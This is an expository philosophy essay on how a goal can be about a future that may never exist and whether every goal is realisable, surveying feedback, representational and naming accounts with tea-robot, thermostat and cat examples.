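# Can a goal refer to a future that has not happened, and can every such goal be realised?

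## The question and the terms it needs

A goal is whatever determines which states of the world an agent acts to bring about. An agent here is any person, animal or machine that acts on its surroundings. Most goals concern the future, so what an agent aims at usually does not exist yet, and sometimes it never will. Philosophers have faced this puzzle when asking how a thought can be about something that does not exist, and engineers and AI researchers have faced it when building machines that plan.

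Suppose someone tells a household robot at half past three to have hot tea ready at four. The kitchen has a kettle, a tap, some cups and a tin of tea leaves. The robot fills the kettle and switches it on. Its movements make sense as steps toward a cup of tea, though that cup of tea doesn't exist for most of the next half hour. Causes do not come after their effects, so whatever moves the robot's arm at half past three must already exist then, and cannot be the cup of tea at four.

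Hot tea might be on the table at four, as the owner ordered. But if the kettle's heating element burns out at twenty to four and nothing else in the house will boil water, the tea will never come. If the owner had instead ordered that tea be ready at four and that there be no tea in the house at four, the order would be impossible to carry out even with a working kettle.

At 3:31, the robot whose kettle will work and the robot whose kettle will fail may be doing exactly the same thing. It would be strange to say that only one of them has the goal of making tea, and that nobody can know which until the heating element fails. So a theory of goals needs to identify something the two robots share at 3:31. This cannot be the cup of tea, because one robot will never make one.

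### States, histories and goals

Software engineers have had practical reasons to be exact about this. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002) wanted to know which goals a designer can safely assign to which part of a system. Their definitions apply to the kitchen example with little change.

A *state* is how the world, or the modelled part of it, is at one moment. Formally, it assigns a value to every variable in the model. Suppose the model of the kitchen has only three variables, each with two values: the kettle works or does not, the water is hot or cold, and the tea is ready or not. There are then eight possible states. A *history* is a sequence of states over time. With one state for each minute from 3:30 to 4:00 inclusive, a history has 31 states, and 8³¹ histories, roughly 10²⁸, are mathematically possible. Most are physically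 absurd, such as one in which the water switches between cold and hot every minute, but the set to choose from includes them all.

On this approach, a goal picks out the set of histories that count as success. "Tea ready at four" picks out every history whose last state has the tea ready, which is exactly half of all histories. Small changes in wording change the set. Letier and van Lamsweerde have a notation for a condition that must hold in some state within a deadline. If "tea by four" means that, then a pot that is ready at ten to four and empty by five to four meets "tea by four" but fails "tea at four".

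The contradictory order picks out the empty set. At the other extreme, all 8³¹ histories satisfy an order to ensure that there either is or is not tea at four. A remark in Villarreal's *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an essay that applies the theory of signs to AI, fits this second extreme. If an agent could not tell its goal state from the alternatives, Villarreal says, it would have no reason to act, since the goal would already count as accomplished.

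Many writers treat goals as single states. *Goal-Directedness*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, defines a goal as a world-state that an agent tries to achieve. The choice of definition matters for a goal such as "tea at four, and don't wake the baby", which constrains every moment until four. It hardly matters for "tea at four" alone, because only the final state counts.

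The *satisfaction condition* of a goal is what would have to be true of the world for the goal to be achieved. The philosopher John Searle used the idea for mental states in general. On his account, as summarised in the University of Western Ontario lecture notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a belief is satisfied when it is true, a desire when it is fulfilled, and an intention when it is carried out. Kissine, discussing Searle, points out that the believer is at fault when a belief does not match the world, whereas an unmet desire is a failure of the world to fit the desire. So the broken kettle leaves the robot's goal unachieved but does not make it false or mistaken.

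Kissine also notes that a desire can be satisfied no matter where the desired thing comes from. A desire for tea at four is satisfied if a neighbour walks in at five to four with a hot pot of tea. An order to *make* tea would have a narrower satisfaction condition, which the neighbour's pot does not meet. People giving orders often don't distinguish the two, but the difference affects whether a robot should keep the kettle on after the neighbour arrives.

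A *utility function* makes finer distinctions than sorting histories into successes and failures. It gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. For example, hot tea at four might score 1, hot tea at a quarter past 0.6, a tepid cup from the hot tap at four 0.2, and no tea 0. Suppose that, on the afternoon with the broken kettle, the robot can also try next door for another kettle, with an even chance of finding one and serving hot tea at a quarter past. Going next door has an expected utility (each outcome's number multiplied by its probability, then added up) of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Using the tap gives 0.2 for certain, so a robot that maximises expected utility goes next door. The original goal alone would give the robot no basis for choosing, because neither plan can produce hot tea at four and both therefore count as failures.

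Any set of histories can serve as a simple utility function that gives 1 to every history in the set and 0 to every history outside it. The contradictory order gives every history 0, and the order for tea or no tea gives every history 1, so neither of these extreme orders ranks any plan above another.

The last term is the *world model*, the agent's internal picture of what exists and how it changes. The robot's world model might contain the three variables and a rule that a working kettle heats the water in four minutes. According to *Goal-Directedness*, a goal-directed agent may internally represent the end state it is after, compare it with its representation of the current state, and plan how to get there. The agent does all this within its world model, which can be wrong. If the element burns out at twenty to four and the model still lists the kettle as working, the robot will follow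 its plan and the water will stay cold.

The satisfaction condition, by contrast, concerns the actual kitchen. If a faulty sensor causes the robot's model to show a full cup while the cup on the table is empty, the goal is unmet.

### Meaningful, realisable, implementable

People who doubt a goal may doubt that it is *meaningful*, *realisable* or *implementable*. Arguments about goals go wrong when people treat evidence for one of these doubts as evidence for another.

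A meaningful goal has a satisfaction condition definite enough to tell success from failure. "Have things ready for four" lacks one if nothing in the household settles which things are meant. The robot could lay out cups or sweep the stairs, and nobody could say whether it had done what the owner wanted. The condition need not settle every borderline case. An order to have tea ready is still meaningful even though nobody has settled whether one teaspoonful in the bottom of a cup counts.

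The contradictory order counts as meaningful by this test, because anyone can judge whether a given afternoon satisfies it, even though the answer is always no. Contradictions can be hard to notice, which is a reason not to call an order meaningless just because nothing could satisfy it. Suppose a robot is told to seat the guests at a round table and give each of them exactly one more cup than the guest on their left. The order is easy to understand, and the robot could start carrying cups at once. The contradiction becomes clear only when someone follows the count all the way round and finds that the first guest must have more cups than they have. It seems better to say that the robot understood an impossible order than that it understood nothing.

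A goal is realisable if some strategy open to the agent can meet it, given what the agent can observe and control. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates this from whether anybody would want the result. It imagines that very rich aliens will pay for a result, and asks whether we could work out how to produce it. We could if they wanted paperclips. We could not if they wanted the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, because that goal contradicts itself, like the tea that must be there and not there. We also could not work out how to make a particular cryptographic hash (a fixed-length scrambled code) of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. That goal involves no contradiction, but nobody knows how to carry out the search it requires.

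The broken kettle fails for a more ordinary reason, which is that the robot controls the switch but not whether the element burns out. Letier and van Lamsweerde define realisability relative to a particular agent, by listing which variables that agent monitors and which it controls. When conditions outside the agent's control can make a goal impossible whatever the agent does, they call this "external unachievability" and count the goal as unrealisable by that agent.

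They require a guarantee, so if the kettle *might* break, tea at four is unrealisable by the robot in their sense, even on an afternoon when the kettle works and the tea arrives on time. They also reject a strategy that always succeeds if it rules out histories that the goal would have allowed, though they note that related work on program specifications drops this demand.

A tea drinker would accept a strategy that works on most days. An engineer responsible for the pump that keeps water out of a mine, one of Letier and van Lamsweerde's examples, has better reason to want a guarantee that the strategy will work. To call a goal "realisable", we therefore need to say whether a strategy must succeed in every case, with high probability, or only in some case.

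An implementable goal is one that a designer or a training process can give to an agent with a feasible amount of time and resources. A designer who wants tea at four may fail to give a robot that goal even if the goal is clear and the robot and kettle are capable of making tea. Suppose she trains the robot by rewarding it whenever a camera sees a cup of brown liquid on the table at four. The robot may learn a goal about tea, about brown liquid or about the camera, and all of these produce the same behaviour during training. A goal can also be easy to implement but impossible to realise. If a robot already knows the phrase "tea at four", typing it into the scheduler takes a few seconds, even in a house where the kettle is broken.

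### Goals as something one can assign

These distinctions matter outside philosophy of mind and software engineering mainly because of the *orthogonality thesis*, a claim about intelligent machines in general. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes final goals as the ultimate objectives that an agent is aiming for. Filling the kettle is a means to the robot's goal of tea at four, which is a final goal if the tea serves no further goal.

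Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. His examples include a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and one that calculates digits of pi indefinitely. Whether he is right has long been disputed. Yudkowsky describes the thesis as a claim about the space of possible designs, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to build, so a goal that nobody knows how to implement is not a counterexample.

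The graph does depend on the assumption that there is such a thing as *the* final goal of an agent, and that this goal could in principle be set to any value without changing the agent's intelligence. That is a substantial assumption, and it is hard to assess without knowing what a final goal is. A machine that calculates the digits of pi indefinitely shows the difficulty more clearly, because it has no last state at which anyone could check whether it has succeeded.

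There is no agreed definition of a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) compares attempts to detect goals from an AI system's behaviour with attempts to find them in its internal states, and finds that each approach makes its own assumptions about what there is to detect. It concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well some formal model of an agent fits the system. This is one of several positions. Three views of what the robot has at 3:31 are well enough supported to be worth examining.

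One view is that the goal is a pattern in the robot's present behaviour. The classic version, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), describes the relevant kind of purposeful behaviour as controlled by an error, the gap between the current state and a final condition. Critics raise the *missing-object problem*, asking how there can be a gap between the kitchen and a cup that never exists.

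Another view is that the goal is a description, carried by the robot, of a possible future that may or may not come about. This view can draw on an observation by the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, that when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist but the object of the thought need not.

The remaining view is that the goal is a sign whose meaning shifts as the agent learns. In *Galatea and the Windup Toy*, Villarreal argues that an agent can represent what does not yet exist only through other signs, and that the agent's goal changes as its world model develops. On this view, if the robot learns at ten to four what tannin is, or what the guests are coming to discuss, its goal may no longer be quite the one it had at half past three, even though the wording of the order is the same.

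## The view that a goal is a pattern in present behaviour

If a cup of tea at four explains what the robot does at half past three, the cause seems to come after its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this was the main reason scientists had given up *teleology*, the explanation of behaviour by its purpose. They wanted to bring purpose back without the backward cause. They proposed looking only at what an observer can see from outside, which is how a system and its surroundings affect each other, and identifying purposeful systems by a pattern in those effects.

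The pattern is *negative feedback*, in which some of a system's output returns as input and reduces the error, the gap between the present state and the final one. A torpedo that seeks its target works this way, so Rosenblueth and colleagues call it purposeful. A clock does not qualify, because its hands are not heading for any final position. Nor does a gun, because although it serves the purposes of whoever fires it, nothing in how it works directs it at a particular target.

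### A thermostat at noon

A thermostat shows the idea more plainly than a torpedo does, though the 1943 essay never mentions one. It is also a much older device. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, opens with a 1624 letter about a furnace that Cornelis Drebbel claimed to have invented, which would keep a fire at any heat its owner wanted.

A thermostat controls a unit that can heat or cool a room. Someone set the dial to 20 °C at breakfast, and at noon the sensor reads 17. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the set point to get an error of 3 degrees, and each minute the unit corrects half of the current error. The room reaches 18.5 after one minute, which leaves an error of 1.5. It reaches 19.25 after two minutes and about 19.6 after three. If *e* is the current error and *k* is the fraction of it that the unit corrects each minute, the error a minute later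 is (1 − *k*)*e*.

The heating runs at noon because the thermostat subtracts the current sensor reading from that morning's dial setting, and the difference, or error, is positive. A room at 20 degrees is not one of the causes. If the heating unit breaks down a minute later, the room stays at 18.5 degrees, the error stays at 1.5, and the thermostat keeps the switch closed to no effect. This answers the missing-object problem, at least for a thermostat, because the error depends only on the dial setting and the sensor reading, which both exist at noon.

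The same equation explains one way of failing. If *k* is 2.5, the unit overcorrects, and the error goes from 3 to −4.5, then to 6.75, then to about −10. The room swings from 17 degrees to 24.5, down to 13.25 and up past 30. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine with this fault, which turns further and further to either side and misses its target. They compare it with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients show no obvious trouble at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand shakes more and more as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. The theory can describe the patient and the machine in the same way, as aiming at something they missed, and this is a real achievement.

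However, Rosenblueth and colleagues say that to reach a goal, a system needs "some signals from the goal" at some time, which fits a torpedo but not a thermostat. The torpedo can detect noise from the ship because the ship is already there. When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, its sensor receives signals only from the room at 17, because the room at 20 does not exist yet. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "goal" both for an object that a system pursues and for a state that it brings about, and only the object can send signals before the goal is reached.

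### What a philosopher objected to

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor called the essay original and provocative, then examined its definitions. The essay defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that, on this definition, a perfectly still object "behaves" if other things move around it. The essay defined a goal as a final condition in which the system reaches a definite correlation with some other object or event. Taylor complained that the essay did not define "correlation", and that in the ordinary sense of the word two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relation at all. In that sense, a stone that has rolled to the foot of a hill has a definite correlation with the hill.

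He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly relying on human purposes. We say the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship because we know why navies buy torpedoes. Its movements would fit equally well with the goal of reaching the source of a noise, or of blowing itself up near metal.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's many objections to their paper. They asked him to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They then asked whether the analysis of the car's behaviour would be importantly different if sensors and mechanical controls steered it instead of a driver. They also answered the objection that a machine's purposes are only those of its designer. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their example of a weapon whose design makes it kill innocent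 people, against its designer's intentions. This could not happen if the weapon's goal were simply the designer's goal.

In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he had owed his readers his own account of purpose. He based it on desire and belief, using both words broadly. For example, he held that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor added that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purpose is.

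That last remark is an objection to the car example. Suppose the man jumps into a doorway and the car drives past. The driver may have meant to kill him or only to frighten him, and the driver knows which. The tyre marks would be the same either way. Rosenblueth and Wiener had a good argument that an observer would describe the two chases in the same way, but it doesn't follow that the description includes everything that makes a chase purposeful.

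### The empty mouse-hole

The best-known animal example in this debate comes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who discussed the subject in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958). In the example, which Tugby takes from a 1963 book, a cat crouches in front of a mouse-hole and nothing comes out. The case is hardest if no mouse has ever lived there and the hole ends in solid brick.

Most people would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse, even though there is no mouse to make a noise or leave a scent, so the cat never gets a signal from its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues did allow for purposeful acts that run without feedback once they have started, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. But the snake's aim still depended on a frog that was there, and the cat has had no such signal from a mouse. Someone might answer that the signals come from the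 hole, since holes of that size often have mice in them. This is probably true of real cats, but it gives up the original claim that the signals come from the goal, and it doesn't explain how the sight of a hole can direct an animal towards a mouse.

Scheffler's other point was that the cat's behaviour does not show which goal it has. Its crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird equally well. When a torpedo hits a ship, the hit gives an observer some reason to think that the ship was the target. The cat gets up and walks away, so no final event favours one hypothesis over the others.

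### Persistence and plasticity

Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, philosophers of science writing in the 1950s and 1960s, had a version of the pattern view that does not need signals from the goal. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, counts both among those who tried to replace talk of goals with terms that do not mention goals. These terms are *plasticity* and *persistence*. In Tugby's summary, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range, it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have kept it from the outcome. A falcon can start its hunt from anywhere over a field and changes course when its prey does. The thermostat brings the room to 20 degrees from 17 or from 24.

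Both definitions are attractive because they use only ordinary causal language. But a system counts as plastic only if it *reaches* the outcome, and the cat does not. Another philosopher, Lowell Nissen, therefore called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories. They work for a species of cat that often catches mice, but explain little about behaviour whose goal is rarely or never achieved.

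The theory can be partly repaired by asking what the cat *would* do. If a mouse came out of the hole, the cat would chase it, round the furniture if necessary. This is true even if the hole ends in brick, so the repaired theory can say that this cat is after a mouse while a cat asleep in the same place is not. But the cat would also drink a bowl of cream if somebody put one down, and it is not crouching there for the sake of cream. Scheffler also saw this problem.

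In opposite cases, the cat has the goal but the conditional is false. Tugby imagines an owner who will produce salmon the moment a mouse appears. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, even though it had been waiting for a mouse all along. Tugby compares this with a puzzle about electrical wires. A wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. But a live wire could be connected to a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so that no current would flow.

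One can add the proviso that the cat's psychology stays the same until the chase is over, which rules out the salmon. This does not help with a hawk that tries to kill its prey but only ever wounds it, because the prey casts odd shadows that disorientate the hawk. The hawk's psychology stays the same throughout, and the conditionals still suggest that its goal is to wound. One can add a further proviso that nothing gets in the way. But without an independent account of what counts as getting in the way, the theory amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of anything, including objects that have no goals.

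Tugby takes these examples as a reason to consider that being directed at a goal is a real property of the cat, and that this property makes the conditionals true when they are true. He does not claim that the examples refute every possible version of the view. The examples do less, however, to undermine the use of the conditionals as evidence of a goal. Someone who released a mouse on Monday, let in a bird on Tuesday and brought cream on Wednesday would learn a good deal about what the cat was waiting for, even if no list of such experiments amounts to a definition.

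### A target inside the loop

Another repair keeps the feedback loop but places the target inside the system. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), William Powers argues that life scientists had misread the standard diagram of a feedback loop for thirty years. According to Powers, the arrow labelled "input" in Wiener's version stands for the *reference signal*, the value with which the system compares what it senses, but psychologists took it to stand for what the senses deliver. The thermostat's reference signal is the 20 on the dial. Engineers draw the signal as coming from outside because people set the dials of machines. An animal has no dial that anyone else can reach, so processes inside the animal must set its reference signals. Powers says that "purpose" is another name for such a signal.

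He also holds that a control system controls its input, not its output. The system's output depends on its input, *q*ₒ = *f*(*q*ᵢ), and its input depends both on its output and on disturbances from elsewhere, *q*ᵢ = *g*(*q*ₒ) + *h*(*q*_d). In the thermostat example, the room is at 20 degrees and the unit is idle when someone opens a window, and the room starts to lose a tenth of a degree a minute. Without the unit, it would lose six degrees in an hour. Under the earlier rule, the temperature settles where half the error equals a tenth of a degree, so the error is 0.2 and the reading is 19.8. The output has gone from nothing to continuous heating, but the reading has hardly changed. The loop holds only the reading steady, so a candle under the sensor will make the unit chill the room.

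In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin uses the same kind of loop to argue against the assumption that goals cannot cause behaviour because causes come before their effects. He says that this straight-line causation does not apply to systems with negative feedback. The loop still contains no backward causation, because each minute's heating depends on an earlier reading and each later reading depends on earlier heating. The goal can be a cause here because the reference signal exists before the behaviour.

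This is a clear improvement in the case of the empty mouse-hole. If the cat's nervous system contains a reference signal for having a mouse in sight, that signal exists whether or not any mouse does. The error stays large, so the cat stays where it is. A cat waiting for a bird would have a different reference signal even if it crouched in exactly the same way, so Powers can also say that only one of the two hypotheses about the cat is right.

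It is harder to say how an observer could tell what an organism's goal is. Powers describes experiments in which a person uses a control to keep a moving cursor on a mark. The person could instead decide to keep it an inch to the left. The experimenter would then record a constant error when the person was making none, and could only stop and persuade the person to aim at the mark again. So an observer who doesn't know the reference signal cannot tell from the behaviour how large the error is. Powers says that we observe reference signals only indirectly, as the states in which an organism prefers to keep its inputs. But a cat that has never met a mouse has never kept its inputs in the state in question.

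Powers must also explain what makes a signal in a cat's brain a signal for a mouse. The thermostat's setting of 20 means 20 degrees because the device compares it with the output of a thermometer. If the same dial were connected to a humidity sensor, the same setting would be a target for humidity. Something must similarly connect the cat's inner signal with mice, including mice that do not exist, and a signal with that connection looks a good deal like a description of what the cat wants. Powers also departs from the method of the 1943 essay, which deliberately ignored the internal organisation of the systems it classified.

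### Guidance from outside

The biologists Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) that a goal-directed thing always moves inside something larger, a *field*, that guides it. A sea turtle, for example, uses the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched. The turtle's behaviour is plastic and persistent because the field is present wherever the turtle starts and however far a current carries it off course. The turtle's brain and muscles are necessary, but in this theory only the field directs. Babcock and McShea describe their idea as using extension in space to solve a riddle about time. The turtle needs no influence from its future arrival because the field already covers the whole route.

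The theory has some experimental support. Dung beetles roll their balls away from the dung pile in a straight line, so that other beetles cannot steal them. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky, the beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept straight. An explanation based only on the beetle's nerves and legs would have left out the sky that was guiding it. The theory also applies very widely. Under it, a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, though minimally, and so is a herd of caribou that moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes.

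A field can outlast the goal it leads to. If a developer has covered the beach with a hotel, the magnetic field will still bring the turtle to the hotel. So the theory can account for goals that no longer exist. But suppose that two turtles from different beaches meet in mid-ocean, and then one swims north and the other south. They start from the same place in the same field, so the difference must come from something in the turtles, and it is hard to see why that should not count as directing them. Babcock and McShea accept that a field is not sufficient for goal-directedness, since most things inside the Milky Way are not guided by it. The turtle example suggests that a field is also not sufficient to determine *which* goal a system has.

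The cat has the same problem, because the light in the kitchen and the smells from the skirting board may lead it to the hole, but they would lead a cat hoping for a bird to the same place. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, say that wanting, in animals, seems to involve explicit representations of the future. Their example is a man who pictures his front yard without pinecones, puts on his shoes, stops for a snack, and eventually goes out to clear the yard. They think fields in the brain may be involved. Their theory permits this because a field must be outside the thing it guides but can still be inside the animal. This account would cover the cat, but through a state of its brain, like Powers's reference signal, and we would again have to ask what makes that state about mice.

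### Failure as part of the pattern

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the fact that a system can fail to reach its goal. Many scientists have identified goals with *attractors*, the states into which a system tends to settle from a range of starting points, as a ball settles at the lowest point of a valley. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if this were right, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. A goal also normally stops influencing a system once it is satisfied, whereas an attractor continues to draw the system towards it.

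They propose that goals are temporary attractors in a landscape that the agent's own actions keep changing, and that purpose is identified by a whole course of behaviour. The agent must begin to act in a way that depends on the goal, and be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method along the way. The way it stops must also make sense in the light of the goal. An agent that succeeds moves on to something else. If it fails, it tries again with a change, tries another method, or turns to another goal that serves the same larger purpose. A washing machine stuck on one programme also repeats itself, but the result doesn't affect what it does next.

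Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that infants make at around eight to twelve months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. A simple attractor theory would imply that the infant's goal was the empty place A, because the hand went there. Barandiaran and Rama can say that the goal was the toy and that the reaching no longer fitted it.

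This gives an observer at the mouse-hole more evidence than any of the earlier proposals. The cat might shift when it hears a scratching sound, try the gap behind the stove, and later sit under the bird table. Each of these is evidence about what it was after and what larger purpose the mouse was meant to serve. But the cat may be called away, or die, before it does any of them. Barandiaran and Rama say that the whole course of the action, including the parts that never happen, must already be implicit in each moment of it. They leave it to other theorists to treat this as a matter of dispositions or of representations. If it is a matter of dispositions, the salmon and the shadows are problems again.

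They do discuss goals that an agent can no longer reach. A migrating bird heads for a breeding ground that climate change has made uninhabitable, and a young musician practises to play in a famous concert hall that has been demolished. The attractor still shapes what the bird and the musician do. But the breeding ground and the concert hall both existed once, and earlier birds and musicians reached them.

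### Goals with no precedent

Feedback can move a system towards a state that has never occurred before. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 31 degrees in a room that has never been warmer than 25. If the sensor reads 17, the error is 14 and the heating comes on. The thermostat only needs a sensor that already measures the right quantity, because the new state is another point on the same scale. Much of what animals and machines do works this way. A bacterium that moves towards food and a body that stays near 37 degrees both correct for disturbances without any idea of the future, and the pattern view explains how they succeed and how they go wrong.

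The people who built the first aeroplanes had no such scale. No aeroplane had ever flown, so none had given off a signal, and no instrument could show the error between a pile of spruce and muslin and a machine that could carry a person. They could measure lift, but they already needed some idea of what they were trying to build to know that lift was worth measuring. An observer who saw only their early attempts might have inferred the wrong goal.

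*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* gives a sensible answer, for everyday cases, to the worry about backward causes. When we look for misplaced car keys, or find our way down to the garage in a power cut, past experience guides us, not a future event. The searcher has held those keys before and would recognise them. The builders of the first aeroplane also had past experience, of birds, kites and engines, but they had to combine it into an idea of something nobody had ever seen.

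## The view that a goal is a description of a possible future

The idea that guided the builders of the first aeroplanes was a description of a heavier-than-air machine that carries a person under its own power. This description existed in their heads and drawings before any such machine did, and it could affect what they measured and how they cut the wood. On the view that a goal is a description, all goals work like this. The agent has a representation now that helps to cause what the agent does now, and only the satisfaction condition concerns the future.

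Kicking a ball is a relation between a person and a ball, so the ball has to exist. Wanting a ball looks like the same sort of relation, which is where the missing-object problem comes from. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano held that every mental act has an object, and he wrote as if the object existed inside the mind. That doesn't suit goals, because a person who wants tea does not want something that is already in her head. Brentano later dropped the idea that the object is in the mind. He accepted that the thinker must exist but the object need not, and concluded that thinking of something only resembles a relation. On this account, wanting tea is a fact about the person, much as being tired is, so she can want tea even if there is none anywhere.

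Philosophers call what a mental state represents its *intentional content*. Such content sets conditions, and Searle points out in *Intentionality* (1983) that "condition" can mean either a requirement or the thing required. An order for tea at four creates a requirement at half past three, while the thing required is a state of the kitchen at four. If the kettle's heating element burns out, the requirement is unchanged, but the thing required never comes about. So the robot whose kettle will work and the robot whose kettle will fail share the same requirement at 3:31.

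Searle also thought that the content of an intention requires more than the content of a desire. In an example he takes from Roderick Chisholm, a man intends to kill his uncle and is so nervous about it while driving that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The intention helped to cause the death, but the man did not carry it out. On Searle's account, part of what the man intended was that the intention itself should lead to the killing in the right way. A description can therefore include how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself, which is how an order to *make* tea differs from a wish for tea.

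This view easily explains the animal cases that were a problem for the pattern view. The cat at the empty hole has the goal of catching whichever animal it represents, mouse or bird. The hawk that only ever wounds its prey still has the goal of killing, because it represents killing. The description does not have to be in words or fit anything possible, so the robot with the impossible seating order can work from a description that no table could match.

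A description alone is not enough for a goal. If somebody tapes a note reading "tea at four" to the robot's back, the robot carries the description but does not have the goal. The robot must also use the description to choose between plans and to notice when a plan has gone wrong, so the view needs something like the feedback loop. Like Powers's theory, it also needs to explain what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another, in this case why the description is about tea. The robot's past dealings with tea are an obvious candidate. Past dealings can also help explain a description of an aeroplane that has no history as a whole, as long as its parts do.

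### A cup of tea and grandmother's cup

The owner who asks for tea at four will accept any cup of tea, but if she also wants it in her grandmother's cup, an identical cup from the same factory will not do. Philosophers draw a corresponding distinction between kinds of *proposition*, the things people believe or assert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* uses "some music is great" as an example of a sentence that expresses a general proposition, which is about no particular individual. "The inventor of bifocals was bald" is about one man, but only because he fits a condition. A *singular* proposition is about an individual directly.

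The entry gives a test for telling direct from indirect reference. David stands at a table with Paul, who lives in New Jersey, on his right and Charles, who lives in Illinois, on his left. David points to his right and says, "He lives in New Jersey." If the two men had swapped places, what David actually said about Paul would still be true, since Paul would still live in New Jersey. But "the person on David's right lives in New Jersey" would be false, because that person would be Charles.

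A similar test works for goals. A hostess may want the person on her right to have a full cup, whoever that is, or she may want Paul to have one. If Paul is on her right and then swaps seats with Charles, she should pour for Charles if she has the first goal and for Paul if she has the second. A goal about Paul is no more mysterious than a belief about him as long as he exists, but a goal about an individual who does not exist yet is harder to explain.

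### Newman 1

Arthur Prior, a logician who worked on time, doubted that anyone could refer to the unborn. Adams (1986), in *Time and Thisness*, quotes Prior's example of a prophet who lives before Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The prophet predicts that one person will be called "Caesar" and be murdered, and that another will be called "Antony" and dally with Cleopatra. Then he says that perhaps the second of these people will be called "Caesar" and be murdered, and the first will be called "Antony". Prior thought this change of mind was spurious, because once both men had lived and died, it would make no sense to ask whether they were the two people the prophet had meant, or which of his two prophecies had come true.

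As Adams reconstructs his argument, Prior holds that there were no singular propositions about Caesar or Antony for the prophet to assert. Adams agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument weak, because the propositions might have existed all along. The prophet might have been unable to assert them only because nothing about a man who did not yet exist could have influenced his thoughts.

Adams prefers an argument from his own birth in 1937. Everything that existed in 1935 could have existed even if he had never been born, but a singular proposition about him could not have existed without him. So no such proposition existed in 1935. The argument assumes that what exists at one time does not depend on which individuals come into existence later. Adams admits that this principle is controversial, and perhaps too strong as he states it. He traces it to an intuition that the future is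 open in a way that the past is not.

One might try to avoid these problems by giving the unborn a name. Kaplan, in *Quantifying In* (1968), considered naming the first child to be born in the twenty-second century "Newman 1". He rejected the idea there, as Adams notes, but was more sympathetic to it in a later paper. The name is meant to be a *rigid designator*, which picks out the same individual in every possible situation we describe. Newman 1 could have been born five minutes sooner, in the twenty-first century, and would still have been Newman 1. So the name does not simply mean "the first child of the twenty-second century", although that description determines who gets it.

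In a 1977 reply, Keith Donnellan used a version of the example in which the first baby of the twenty-first century is baptised John. He thought it would be outrageous to tell John, years later, that people had known some twenty-five years before his birth that he would be the first child of the century. They had known only that the name given in advance would apply to whoever was born first. In Donnellan's view, the ceremony introduces a name that nobody can yet use to have beliefs about the child. John would now be in his twenties, and it would still be strange to claim to have known about him in 1977.

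Adams considers several explanations of the strangeness. Donnellan's own is that we can use a name to think about an individual only if that individual played a part in how we came by the name. Another is that people did know something about the child, but only under the name "Newman 1", just as someone can know things about the evening star without realising that it is also the morning star. "Newman 1" might instead express a property that only this child could have, such as being the first child of the century in the actual world. Or a sentence containing "Newman 1" might be a general statement, short for saying that there will be a first child and that the rest of the sentence is true of that child. Adams does not choose between these, but he says that the name lets us know nothing more informative than that if exactly one child comes first, that child will be the first.

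The same goes for goals. Suppose a rich woman leaves money for a silver cup, to go to Newman 1. Her goal is general, but it is a perfectly good one, and her trustees can carry out the will without knowing who the child is. They do have to settle questions about the description, such as which time zone counts and what to do if two babies arrive in the same second. Suppose two babies are due around midnight, and a doctor delays one birth by a minute, so the other baby gets the cup. The delayed baby's parents may be annoyed with the doctor, but they cannot complain that the dead woman really meant *their* baby, for the same reason that nobody can ask which prophecy was about Caesar.

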